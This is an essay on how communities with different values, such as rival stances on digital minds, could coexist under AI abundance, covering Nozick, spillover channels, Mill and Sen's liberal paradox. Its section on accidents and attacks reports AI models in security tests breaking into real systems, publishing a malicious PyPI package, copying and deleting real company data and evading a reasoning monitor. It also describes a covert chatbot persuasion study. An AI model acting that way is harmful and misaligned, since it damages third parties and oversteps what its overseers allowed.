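# Managing spillovers between communities with different values in a world of AI abundance

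## Why people propose many communities, and what the proposal leaves unsolved

People who disagree about how to live usually share one set of laws, and much of politics is a contest over whose ideals those laws follow. Each group could instead form a separate community with its own rules, under a minimal common framework that keeps communities from attacking one another and lets individuals move between them. The best-known version of this proposal is in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Writers on the future of artificial intelligence have recently returned to it, partly because very productive AI could let small groups afford to build whole societies to their taste.

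A value community is a group that governs itself by a shared idea of how to live. It may hold territory, or its members may live among other people. A spillover, which economists call an externality, is an effect of one community's conduct on outsiders who did not agree to it. AI abundance is a state in which AI has made most goods and skilled work very cheap, though land, energy, status and safety may stay scarce. Ramsahoye (2026) points out in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that states already own the vast majority of land, so a group that wants to found a new society has no obvious place to put it.

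Abundance would give people some of the means to live apart, and it might also strengthen their wish to do so. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that much of this agreement exists because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may disagree about that. For example, someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one and someone who thinks it is one in which desires are satisfied will both want better medicine today. With far more technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with few desires, which the second could regard as hardly a life at all.

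### Ash and Birch

Two invented neighbours show what separation would and would not achieve. Ash runs digital minds, meaning software systems that may have experiences or interests that count morally. Its law lets owners use them as they like, which includes copying them, working them without rest and deleting them. Birch holds that such minds are persons. Each community has its own territory, its own law and enough wealth to need little from the other. They still meet in four ways:

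- Ash's data centres warm a river that the two communities share.
- People move from one to the other, sometimes with property or obligations that their new home does not recognise.
- Companies in Ash sell online services to Birch's residents.
- Birch's residents know what happens inside Ash and object to it.

The objection is a case of moral spillover, a loss that people suffer from knowing about conduct elsewhere that they think is wrong, even though it does not affect them materially. Birch's residents would probably reject that description, because they see the minds in Ash as the victims and their own distress as a minor matter. The neighbours therefore disagree about who is harmed as well as how much, and a border does not resolve either question.

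### Whether the disagreement will last

Separate communities would be a stopgap if everyone were going to agree in the end. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on AI safety assumes eventual agreement. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Under it, rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs and values. Leibo and his co-authors, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind writing in their own names, treat the axiom as optional, like Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They assume instead that disagreement will persist indefinitely, and ask what would let people live together under that condition.

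Leibo and colleagues use everyday examples such as fairness, which can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. Each meaning leads to different schools, workplaces and ways of settling disputes. They cite research in which such differences persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They argue that courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold societies together, even among people who never come to share each other's values.

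There is a serious case for the opposite hope, that people will come to agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that an advanced AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become the people they wished to be. On this view, moral disagreements are mostly mistakes. Some plainly are. For example, two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, and better evidence could bring them together. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has also moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the status of women. Human beings may also be bad at moral reasoning. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Superintelligent advisers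 might resolve moral questions that people have argued about for millennia.

Forethought sets out these considerations and finds them too weak. People's values may be close today only because they have changed little compared with how far they could change, just as two people walking in different directions from one spot are still close after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. Past agreement also sometimes came from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Better advice might not change people's aims either, since they could choose advisers who take their existing beliefs for granted, as politicians do.

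The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so alien to most people that they would not act on it even after learning it. If there is none, people who start with different intuitions and different ways of correcting them have no particular reason to reach the same moral views.

Neither work proves that disagreement is permanent. The studies that Leibo and his co-authors rely on concern people reasoning with ordinary human help, so they can't show what a thousand years of superintelligent advice would do. Forethought's dilemma covers that case, but it rests more on philosophical judgement than on observation. The practical argument for planning around disagreement doesn't depend on permanence, because Ash and Birch have to share a river now and may not agree for a long time.

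Disagreement over how to treat digital minds may also be among the slowest to resolve. Forethought observes that many moral advances came about because the wronged group protested, organised and went on strike. But designers could build digital minds that never complain.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick held that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people, their property and their contracts and does little else. Many readers find this ideal bleak. In the last part of his book, he tries to show that such a state could be inspiring, starting with a thought experiment.

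Nozick supposes that you can imagine any world you would like to live in, together with its inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, and may stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants may do the same. He calls a world that everyone is free to leave an association, and a world that forbids some of its members to leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather belong to and believe would last.

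Nozick argues that nobody could run such an association as an absolute monarch who exploits the rest, because the others would leave for a copy of the same world without him. More generally, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all do better by leaving together. Nozick links this condition to the "core" in game theory, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by acting independently.

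He also concludes that competition between associations would give a newcomer his marginal contribution, the amount his presence adds. An association will admit him only if its members gain at least as much from having him as they give up to get him. Because he can imagine any number of rival associations, they bid against one another until he receives that full amount. Members may instead share by some other principle, provided they all accept it.

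Nozick offers this as an intuitive argument and admits he has not shown that stable associations exist. Stability can fail if, for example, a community of *n* members produces a total benefit of *n*² and divides it equally. Each member then gets *n*, so everyone always prefers a larger community and no community is stable.

People in the actual world start, join and leave communities, rather than imagining worlds as they do in the thought experiment. Nozick writes that "Utopia will consist of utopias", and he gives two main reasons for wanting many communities. First, people differ too much for one society to suit them all. His list of people whom a single ideal would have to serve includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner. Second, even if one kind of society were best for everybody, nobody could work out its design in advance, so it would be better to let people try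 many and abandon the failures, which he calls a filter device.

The communities need not be liberal. A commune may require equal sharing from anyone who remains a member, and a religious community may restrict books or sexual conduct. The framework forbids only forcing a way of life on others. Nozick accepts that "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern, will oppose it. "Missionary" utopians, who want to convert everyone but only by persuasion, can support it, and so can those who just want their own pattern to exist somewhere. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that even imperialists may have a community run on their own principles, so long as they do not impose them on anyone else.

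### Costless exit and separate worlds

In the thought experiment, people can leave an imagined world with almost no difficulty or loss, and imagined worlds cannot affect each other. Much of the argument depends on these two features, and Bader identifies both as gaps between the model and the real world.

A community's stability is good evidence that its members prefer it when they can leave easily, but not when leaving is so hard that people may stay in a community they dislike. Nozick partly concedes this when he remarks that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling someone to leave, since a long-standing member has friends and roots in the place. He suggests that newcomers can insist on a contract that promises compensation if the community later changes its character, and can use the money to leave. AI abundance would make that compensation easier to pay, though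 it would not replace the friends they leave behind. How often dissatisfied people do leave is an empirical question. Bader adds that if the difficulty of moving traps people, a state that does more than Nozick's minimal one might bring them closer to utopia by making it easier to move.

Ash raises a harder problem, because exit only helps those whom the law allows to leave. Nozick gives the power to leave to every "rational creature", meaning any being with the properties that give humans their full rights. He declines in a footnote to say what those properties are, which is the very question Ash and Birch dispute.

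He also saw that someone might cheat by imagining inhabitants who want nothing more than to live in his world, "even though in it they are abject slaves". In 1974 this was a flaw in a thought experiment, so he ruled it out by stipulation, but a maker of digital minds might actually be able to do it. Ramsahoye describes states that manufacture members whose values leave them with no desire to leave. Bader shows that the stability test does not guard against such methods, because it depends on whether people's preferences match their community and not on how they came by those preferences, so Ash would pass if its minds were content by design.

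The assumption of separate worlds fails more obviously. Bader responds by excluding coercion, so that nobody is forced to belong to a community. But most spillovers are not coercion of that kind. Ash's warm water may kill fish in Birch without forcing anyone to move or stay. Clear rights over the river would help, but the framework does not assign them. Bader notes that its central authority must stop communities from seizing one another's assets, yet the argument for the framework does not determine who owns what. Nozick discusses property at length earlier in the book, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never spells out the principles by which people justly acquire things in the first place.

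The framework can in principle give everyone the community they most want to belong to, but it cannot satisfy everyone's wishes about how other communities live, because these conflict directly. Birch wants Ash to stop, and Ash wants to carry on. Bader therefore defines the utopian achievement only by people's preferences about their own community. The definition is coherent, but it leaves out the preference that Birch's residents may hold most strongly.

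Nozick thought that knowing about other people's nonconformity may make someone very unhappy without harming them or violating their rights. He was less sure about conduct that people cannot avoid seeing. He could not decide whether the majority in a village may ban what it finds offensive on the public streets, and wrote that he raised the question "only to leave" it.

### Later versions

Writers who took up the idea after Nozick gave different accounts of what lies between the communities. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the sea in this metaphor is the liberal society and the islands are associations. Kukathas would give minority groups no special rights but would let them run themselves illiberally,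 since members who object can leave. In his view, freedom of association is valuable even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs. But without a higher authority, it is hard to see who would settle the dispute over the river.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave that job to a government. In his essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard opens a chain of empty islands to anyone who can gather enough like-minded colonists, and a United Government, or UniGov, handles relations between the communities. UniGov stops wars and keeps one community's carbon emissions from threatening the others. It also stops communities from broadcasting unwanted media into one another, which Alexander calls memetic contamination. It teaches every child about the other islands and gives free passage to anyone who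 wants to leave. It may also tax people who raise their children in a community with expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

UniGov has a long list of duties for a government that Alexander says does very little, and several of them require contested judgements. Alexander covers carbon in a few lines, saying that UniGov could use its army if a community refused to stop emitting. He gives no method for deciding how much carbon, or how much warm water, is too much.

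In a 2020 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson divided the design of a utopia into three parts. The "garden" is the rich internal life of its residents. The "world" is the larger setting, which coordinates some things and fails to coordinate others. The "wall" between them is the whole interface through which residents deal with outsiders. Gardens depend on local detail, so there is little to say about them in general. Walls may be more alike, because every community has to deal with strangers whose norms it cannot assume or judge. Hanson's example of a suitable arrangement is payment for results, where the buyer does not need to understand or trust the seller's methods. This would suit Birch's purchases from Ash if Birch cared only about the quality of the service, but Birch objects to the method.

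The philosopher William MacAskill is less committed to any final arrangement. He uses the term viatopia for an intermediate state in which society is on track for a very good future but has not yet decided what that future is. He thinks viatopia should, among other things, allow many moral points of view to flourish. Separate communities might be part of it, and they would also keep options open in case some of them turn out to be badly wrong.

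Ramsahoye thinks Nozick's "meta-utopia" is the closest that people writing about AI alignment and related subjects have come to agreeing on a good future, but he complains that few have examined how it would work. He classifies possible futures by cultural integrity, which is a community's ability to keep its way of life and pass it on, and permeability, which is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. When both are high, the result is the many-cultured world that Nozick's followers want. If borders are open but cultures are weak, one culture may spread and replace the rest. If borders are closed, strong cultures become sealed enclaves and weak ones stagnate.

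Aaron Aggarwal's article describes what he calls the symmetry problem. The barriers that protect a community from outside influence also trap its members and keep out ideas they might learn from. If Birch blocked Ash's online services to avoid supporting a practice it abhors, its residents would know less about Ash, including any reasons to move there. Aggarwal thinks a workable middle ground depends on whether defences can stop manipulation while letting through people and honest argument. He leaves open whether advanced AI would make such defences possible.

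## Which spillovers AI shrinks and which it enlarges

A community needs to know what crosses its border to choose sensible defences. What Ash does can affect Birch through the river, trade, the online services that Birch's residents use, software that malfunctions or attacks, and, in the worst case, a weapon of mass destruction. AI should make some of these harms easier to measure and pay for, but it makes others easier to cause.

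### Shared air and water

Physical spillovers travel through things that communities cannot easily divide, such as a river or the atmosphere. Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat. If Ash ran a one-gigawatt centre and put all its heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second, the water would warm by about 2.4°C. With cheap sensors and a good model of the river, both sides could know this and estimate the damage to Birch's fish.

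*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defense of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, gives the most hopeful account of this channel. Following the economist Ronald Coase, they treat externalities as failures of bargaining. If the warm water costs Birch's fishery more than a cooling tower would cost Ash, the two have reason to agree on a tower no matter who starts with the right to the river, though that right determines who pays. Such deals often fail because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the parties, negotiating, and enforcing the agreement. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to lower these costs by making it cheaper to detect fraud, monitor compliance, and make promises that others can rely on.

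Goldstein and Salib also expect governments to get better at pricing harm. A Pigouvian tax charges polluters for the damage they do to other people. It works only if someone can estimate that damage, and AI could make the estimates much better. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a vastly larger population would cancel these gains, even though each harm might then have more victims. That would require local effects to reach everyone everywhere, which they think almost never happens. A car crash, for example, endangers people near the car. They think the effects most likely to reach everybody are good ones, such as scientific discoveries.

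This reasoning works well for the river but less well for the atmosphere, because carbon emissions reach everybody. Goldstein and Salib mention the carbon tax as a standard tool, but separate communities would need an authority that could collect it from all of them, and better measurement does not create one. Abundance may also increase total pollution. If AI halves the pollution from each unit of output while output grows tenfold, pollution rises to five times its original level. Goldstein and Salib give reasons to expect improvement but no measurements, so it is uncertain even whether pollution will rise or fall.

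Prices also reflect what people can pay, so a poor community's losses count for less than a rich one's. Goldstein and Salib recognise this and recommend redistribution. A government can redistribute among its own citizens, but perhaps no one can impose redistribution between communities. The digital minds in Ash have nothing to bargain with, so prices leave out their losses entirely. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights and duties to AIs that have goals of their own, but Ash's law rests on refusing to do so.

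### Competition and self-sufficiency

Communities also affect each other through prices. If Birch forbids unpaid digital labour and Ash relies on it, Ash's companies can undercut Birch's. Economists don't usually count this as an externality that needs correcting, because customers gain from the lower prices that hurt the rival firms. But Birch can still lose income by living by its values. It could avoid this competition by making everything it needs. The hope that abundance will make separation easy depends largely on whether small groups can do this.

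Hanson (1999) argued in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists habitually overestimate self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies, tiny all-purpose factories or communities with private law, each needing little from the rest of the world. Yet modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour in which specialists improve by working near one another and trading with everyone else. Hanson accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but argued that small connected groups were improving too and remained far ahead.

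Some of his argument is out of date. He doubted that software would gain broad common sense unless someone copied human minds, and he noted that an all-purpose factory would need AI far beyond anything then available. AI now supplies much of that missing expertise. A small community with its own copy of a capable model could have engineering and medical knowledge that once took a large country to maintain, but it would still need machines to act on that knowledge. In the June 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says the arrival of self-sufficient AI depends on humanoid robots.

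Some also argue that AI will make control more centralised. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, who often cannot put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data and process far more of it in one place.

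In their model, a headquarters and *N* local managers decide who should own the local assets, such as the cafés in a chain. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps something if talks with headquarters break down. Central ownership allows better coordination. When the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

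Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra investment, α is the share of that value a manager could realise alone, and *K* is the number of assets headquarters can process. With ten managers and α at one half, central control is better only if λ exceeds about 8.1 when headquarters can process two assets, or about 1.6 when it can process all ten. AI raises *K*, so central control is better in more cases.

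Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American business. The four largest firms' share of US retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today, and other research links concentration to spending on information technology. Most of this happened before modern AI, and the evidence concerns companies rather than communities. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe opposing forces, including laws that keep data local and people's wish to have humans make certain decisions. Their reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the knowledge at headquarters becomes easy to copy, local owners may be able to manage without headquarters.

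The two views are more compatible than they seem. AI could make even an isolated Birch rich enough to have good hospitals and plenty of food, but it would still be poorer than a connected Birch, perhaps by a growing margin. People who mainly want a comfortable life on their own terms may accept that. The gap matters more for land and military security, where what a community can get depends on how it compares with its rivals. Birch may also buy its AI from a few large suppliers and depend on their choices about what the AI will say.

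### Persuasion and culture

Any service that talks to people can persuade them. Two large experiments from 2026 seem at first to give conflicting results on how much this matters.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Many of the researchers were from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. For example, elite debaters chose the topics, were paid to do research beforehand and competed for prizes of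 up to £1,000.

Compared with the control chat, ordinary participants moved opinion 4.7 points more, professional canvassers 6.9, the debaters (including four world champions) 8.3, and AI about 13. Debaters who then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

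AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

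Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 US voters, who spent four weeks getting familiar with it and then used it for another eight. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

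Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert argument, too little to distinguish from chance, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

Both experiments show that an open conversation can be very persuasive. Their results differ because Hackenburg and colleagues made sure that such a conversation took place, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users in the covert group never saw it raise the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

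Rarity is only part of the explanation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to make the argument were no more persuaded, and the estimated effect on people who did receive it was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention probably persuades much less than a real discussion. Sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also matter, because persuasion fades and some covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey.

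This suggests that hidden messages in Ash's ordinary online services threaten Birch less than an AI tutor or companion that residents choose to talk with at length. Users in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would deter a company with competitors more than a government that supplied the only permitted chatbot. Velez and colleagues studied one issue for eight weeks and changed only the chatbot's instructions, so we can learn little from their result about how growing up with such a system would affect a culture.

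US campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nothing like the laboratory results has yet appeared in real politics.

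Some evidence also supports a defence that would block deception without blocking argument, as Aggarwal's symmetry problem requires. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but it was much worse at promoting the theories when told to give only accurate information. Birch could require the same of foreign chatbots and check their answers regularly. This would still let through accurate arguments for Ash's way of life, which perhaps Birch should not block.

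### Accidents and attacks

Software can also do harm far from where its operators meant it to stay. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

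Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

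Anthropic first disclosed three of these cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at the time considered them closer to operational failures. It now also faults the models, which explained away evidence that the internet was real, something Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no concealment and no coordination between models. In a simulated test based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

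These figures do not show how often ordinary use goes wrong. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent every incident of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

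The PyPI case matters most for separate communities, because the package spread through a repository that programmers everywhere use. Even if Birch banned such models from its territory, its programmers could still install the package.

Deliberate attacks can use the same routes. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. The supply of skilled people used to limit how many attacks a small group could mount, and AI loosens that limit. AI also helps defenders. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the company's own incidents, but another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.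 The harm is also hard to price when the victim doesn't know who caused it.

### Catastrophic weapons

An engineered virus could start in one community and kill people in all of them, and no later payment could make up for the deaths. AI might help small groups do work that used to require a state's experts. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this possibility when discussing revolutions, citing Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" that new technology may put powerful weapons within the reach of ordinary citizens. Their section on externalities leaves it out, although it may be the clearest exception to the claim that harms stay local.

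Having many independent communities could increase the danger. If each of *n* communities has a probability *p* of releasing such a weapon in a given year, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one release that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.1%, this is about 1% for ten communities and 63% for a thousand. These numbers are illustrative, and communities might reduce *p* by inspecting one another. Still, Birch has a reason to care about safety in Ash's laboratories even if it can ignore almost everything else in Ash.

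The recent evidence is thin. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These attempts show that some people want AI's help with this, but not how close anyone came to a working weapon or how much AI contributed. The case for expecting this danger to grow therefore rests mainly on argument, but the possible harm is large enough that most plans for separate communities include some common control over weapons.

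### What distance can solve

Communities could in principle escape many spillovers by moving very far apart. One such arrangement, stratified utopia, would divide the cosmos into shells around the Earth. It relies on people's values requiring different resources. Someone who wants to raise children and be admired by friends needs modest resources close to home, while someone who wants to create as much wellbeing as possible needs vast resources that can be in distant galaxies.

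Suppose one group values all nearby resources at 100 points in total and all distant resources at 1, and another group does the reverse. If they split both equally, each gets 50.5 points. If the first group takes all the nearby resources and the second takes all the distant ones, each gets 100.

Enough distance would end disputes over rivers and most competition for customers. It would also protect local control, because a central authority cannot manage events that are over before its signals arrive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make this point about vehicles on Mars, which have to act on their own. But messages would still arrive eventually, so the arrangement includes firewalls that stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones. People behind a firewall could not choose to join a community they had never heard of, which would defeat much of the purpose of letting them choose.

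Distance also doesn't help when two groups want the same place. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Nor does distance help people who object to a practice wherever it happens. If Ash's digital minds are persons, as Birch believes, moving Ash to another galaxy would leave those minds just as badly off and give Ash room to make many more.

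Space colonies are not an option for today's communities. Hanson pointed out that a space colony would have to supply nearly all its own materials and energy. Colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, he noted, yet few people wanted those either.

| Channel | Likely effect of AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical effects and shared resources | Harm becomes easier to measure and settle, but total harm may rise with output | Weak: mostly economic argument |
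| Economic competition | Separation gets cheaper in absolute terms, but isolated communities may fall further behind | Moderate for concentration among firms, weak for communities |
| Persuasion and culture | Larger where people have long conversations with AI; small so far for covert persuasion in ordinary use | Strong for immediate effects, limited for everyday use, very weak for cultural change over years |
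| Accidents and attacks | Larger, though AI also improves defence | Strong that incidents occur, weak on how often and on whether attack or defence gains more |
| Catastrophic weapons | Probably larger | Weak: argument and reports of attempted misuse |

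## When the harm is knowing what others do

A moral spillover requires only information to cross a border. Even if Birch settled the river dispute, made its own goods and checked every foreign chatbot, its residents would still know what Ash does to its digital minds. Hiding the facts from the residents would end their distress, but it wouldn't help the digital minds, and neither would moving Ash far away.

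Compensation doesn't work well here either. Ash can pay a fishery for dead fish, but someone who thinks that Ash enslaves people may be insulted by an offer of money for the upset. If abundance settles most quarrels over goods, moral objections will make up a larger share of those that remain. Their number may also grow, because cheap computing would let Ash run many more minds.

Abundance could also remove some of these conflicts. If software that has no experiences could do the same work at nearly the same price, Ash might switch to it, just as a cheap substitute for meat would make it easier to close farms. A substitute would not help where a community values the practice itself, as with animal sacrifice in a religious rite. These claims all rest on argument rather than data.

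### Mill's harm principle

The usual liberal answer is that being upset by other people's conduct gives nobody a right to stop it. The classic statement is the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. His own good is not a sufficient reason, although others may argue with him or avoid him. In the chapter *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, Mill gives society jurisdiction over conduct as soon as it damages other people's interests, but none over conduct that need not affect other adults "unless they like".

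The harm principle is only as clear as its definition of harm. If distress counts, the principle protects very little, because most ways of living upset somebody. Mill refused to count it, writing that a person's attachment to his own opinion and a stranger's offence at it are no more comparable than an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg later defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. His version of the principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes, concerns harm to "persons other than the actor". Ash and Birch could both accept this version, Ash because it does not think its minds are persons and Birch because it thinks they are.

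The British judge Patrick Devlin rejected the harm principle and thought a society may use criminal law to defend its shared morality when feeling is strong and widespread enough. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, Devlin judged that feeling in Britain around 1960 was strong enough to justify laws against cruelty to animals but not against consensual homosexual sex. Many readers today would accept both results, but the reasoning is odd because cruelty hurts the animal however many people mind. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that if people had a right not to be distressed by the mere thought of what others do, everyone would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to.

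Mill also applied his view to whole communities. He disliked Mormon polygamy and thought it bad for women, but he denied that any community has "a right to force another to be civilized", provided that the people who suffer under the bad law have not asked outsiders for help and that anyone dissatisfied is free to leave. Ash's minds cannot leave, and their makers could design them never to ask for help.

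### Sen's liberal paradox

Suppose everyone did agree on which decisions belong to whom. The economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting those decisions can still conflict with giving people what they all prefer. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagines a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd. There are three options:

- *a*: the prude reads the book
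- *b*: the lewd reads it
- *c*: no one reads it

The prude ranks the outcomes *c*, *a*, *b*. He would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to the lewd, whom he considers easily influenced. The lewd ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. He would enjoy the book, but the blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains that he wants even more to corrupt the prude.

Sen then applies two principles. Minimal liberalism says that at least two people must each have some pair of options on which their own preference decides how society ranks them. The Pareto principle says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank it higher. They give three rankings:

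1. Options *a* and *c* differ only in whether the prude reads, so he decides, and society ranks *c* above *a*.
2. Options *b* and *c* differ only in whether the lewd reads, so he decides, and society ranks *b* above *c*.
3. Both people prefer *a* to *b*, so society ranks *a* above *b*.

Society therefore ranks *c* above *a*, *a* above *b*, and *b* above *c*. Whichever option it picks, another ranks higher. Sen's theorem is that no rule for making social choices can satisfy both principles for every possible set of preferences.

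The result holds even if the two people's decisions have no option in common. Suppose one person decides between *x* and *y* and ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, while another decides between *z* and *w* and ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Respecting their rights means ranking *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. But both prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, so the combined ranking is again a loop.

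Suppose a laboratory that is closing down has one copy of a digital mind to give away. Birch can run it (*a*), Ash can run it (*b*), or it can stay switched off (*c*). Birch thinks it wrong to put the mind to work, so it prefers *c*, but it would rather run the mind itself than let Ash do so, because Birch would at least let the mind rest. Ash thinks leaving the mind off is a waste, and would most like Birch to run it, since Birch could then hardly keep condemning Ash. Each community decides what runs on its own territory, so Birch chooses *c* over *a* and Ash chooses *b* over *c*. Both prefer *a* to *b*, which creates the same loop as before.

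The loop appears only because Ash also cares about what Birch does. If Ash just wanted the mind for itself, it would put *b* first, and Ash would run the mind and Birch would be unhappy, with no paradox. Many moral spillovers are probably of this simpler kind, although the loop can return once Birch has something to trade, such as money to pay Ash to stop.

### Ways out of the paradox

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people may waive a right when using it would backfire. If the prude uses his right not to read the book, the lewd will use his own right and read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. The prude therefore does better to waive his right and read it himself. Society then picks *a* (the prude reads), which both prefer to *b* (the lewd reads).

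The proposal is natural because people waive rights in this way whenever they sign a contract. But once the lewd has given up the book, the prude would rather leave it unread, so somebody would have to check that he reads it. Sen objected that policing such a promise would itself intrude on private life. Birch would also have to do something it believes is wrong to keep Ash from doing it in a worse way. Some residents would accept that reasoning, while others would refuse to take part whatever the alternative. And if the mind is a person, Birch has no right to waive its freedom.

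Nozick replies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights remove certain matters from collective choice rather than rank outcomes, and society chooses only among what remains. The prude decides not to read, the lewd decides to read, and the result is *b*. This avoids the loop, but both people like *b* less than *a*. They may make a deal to reach *a*, though nothing obliges them to.

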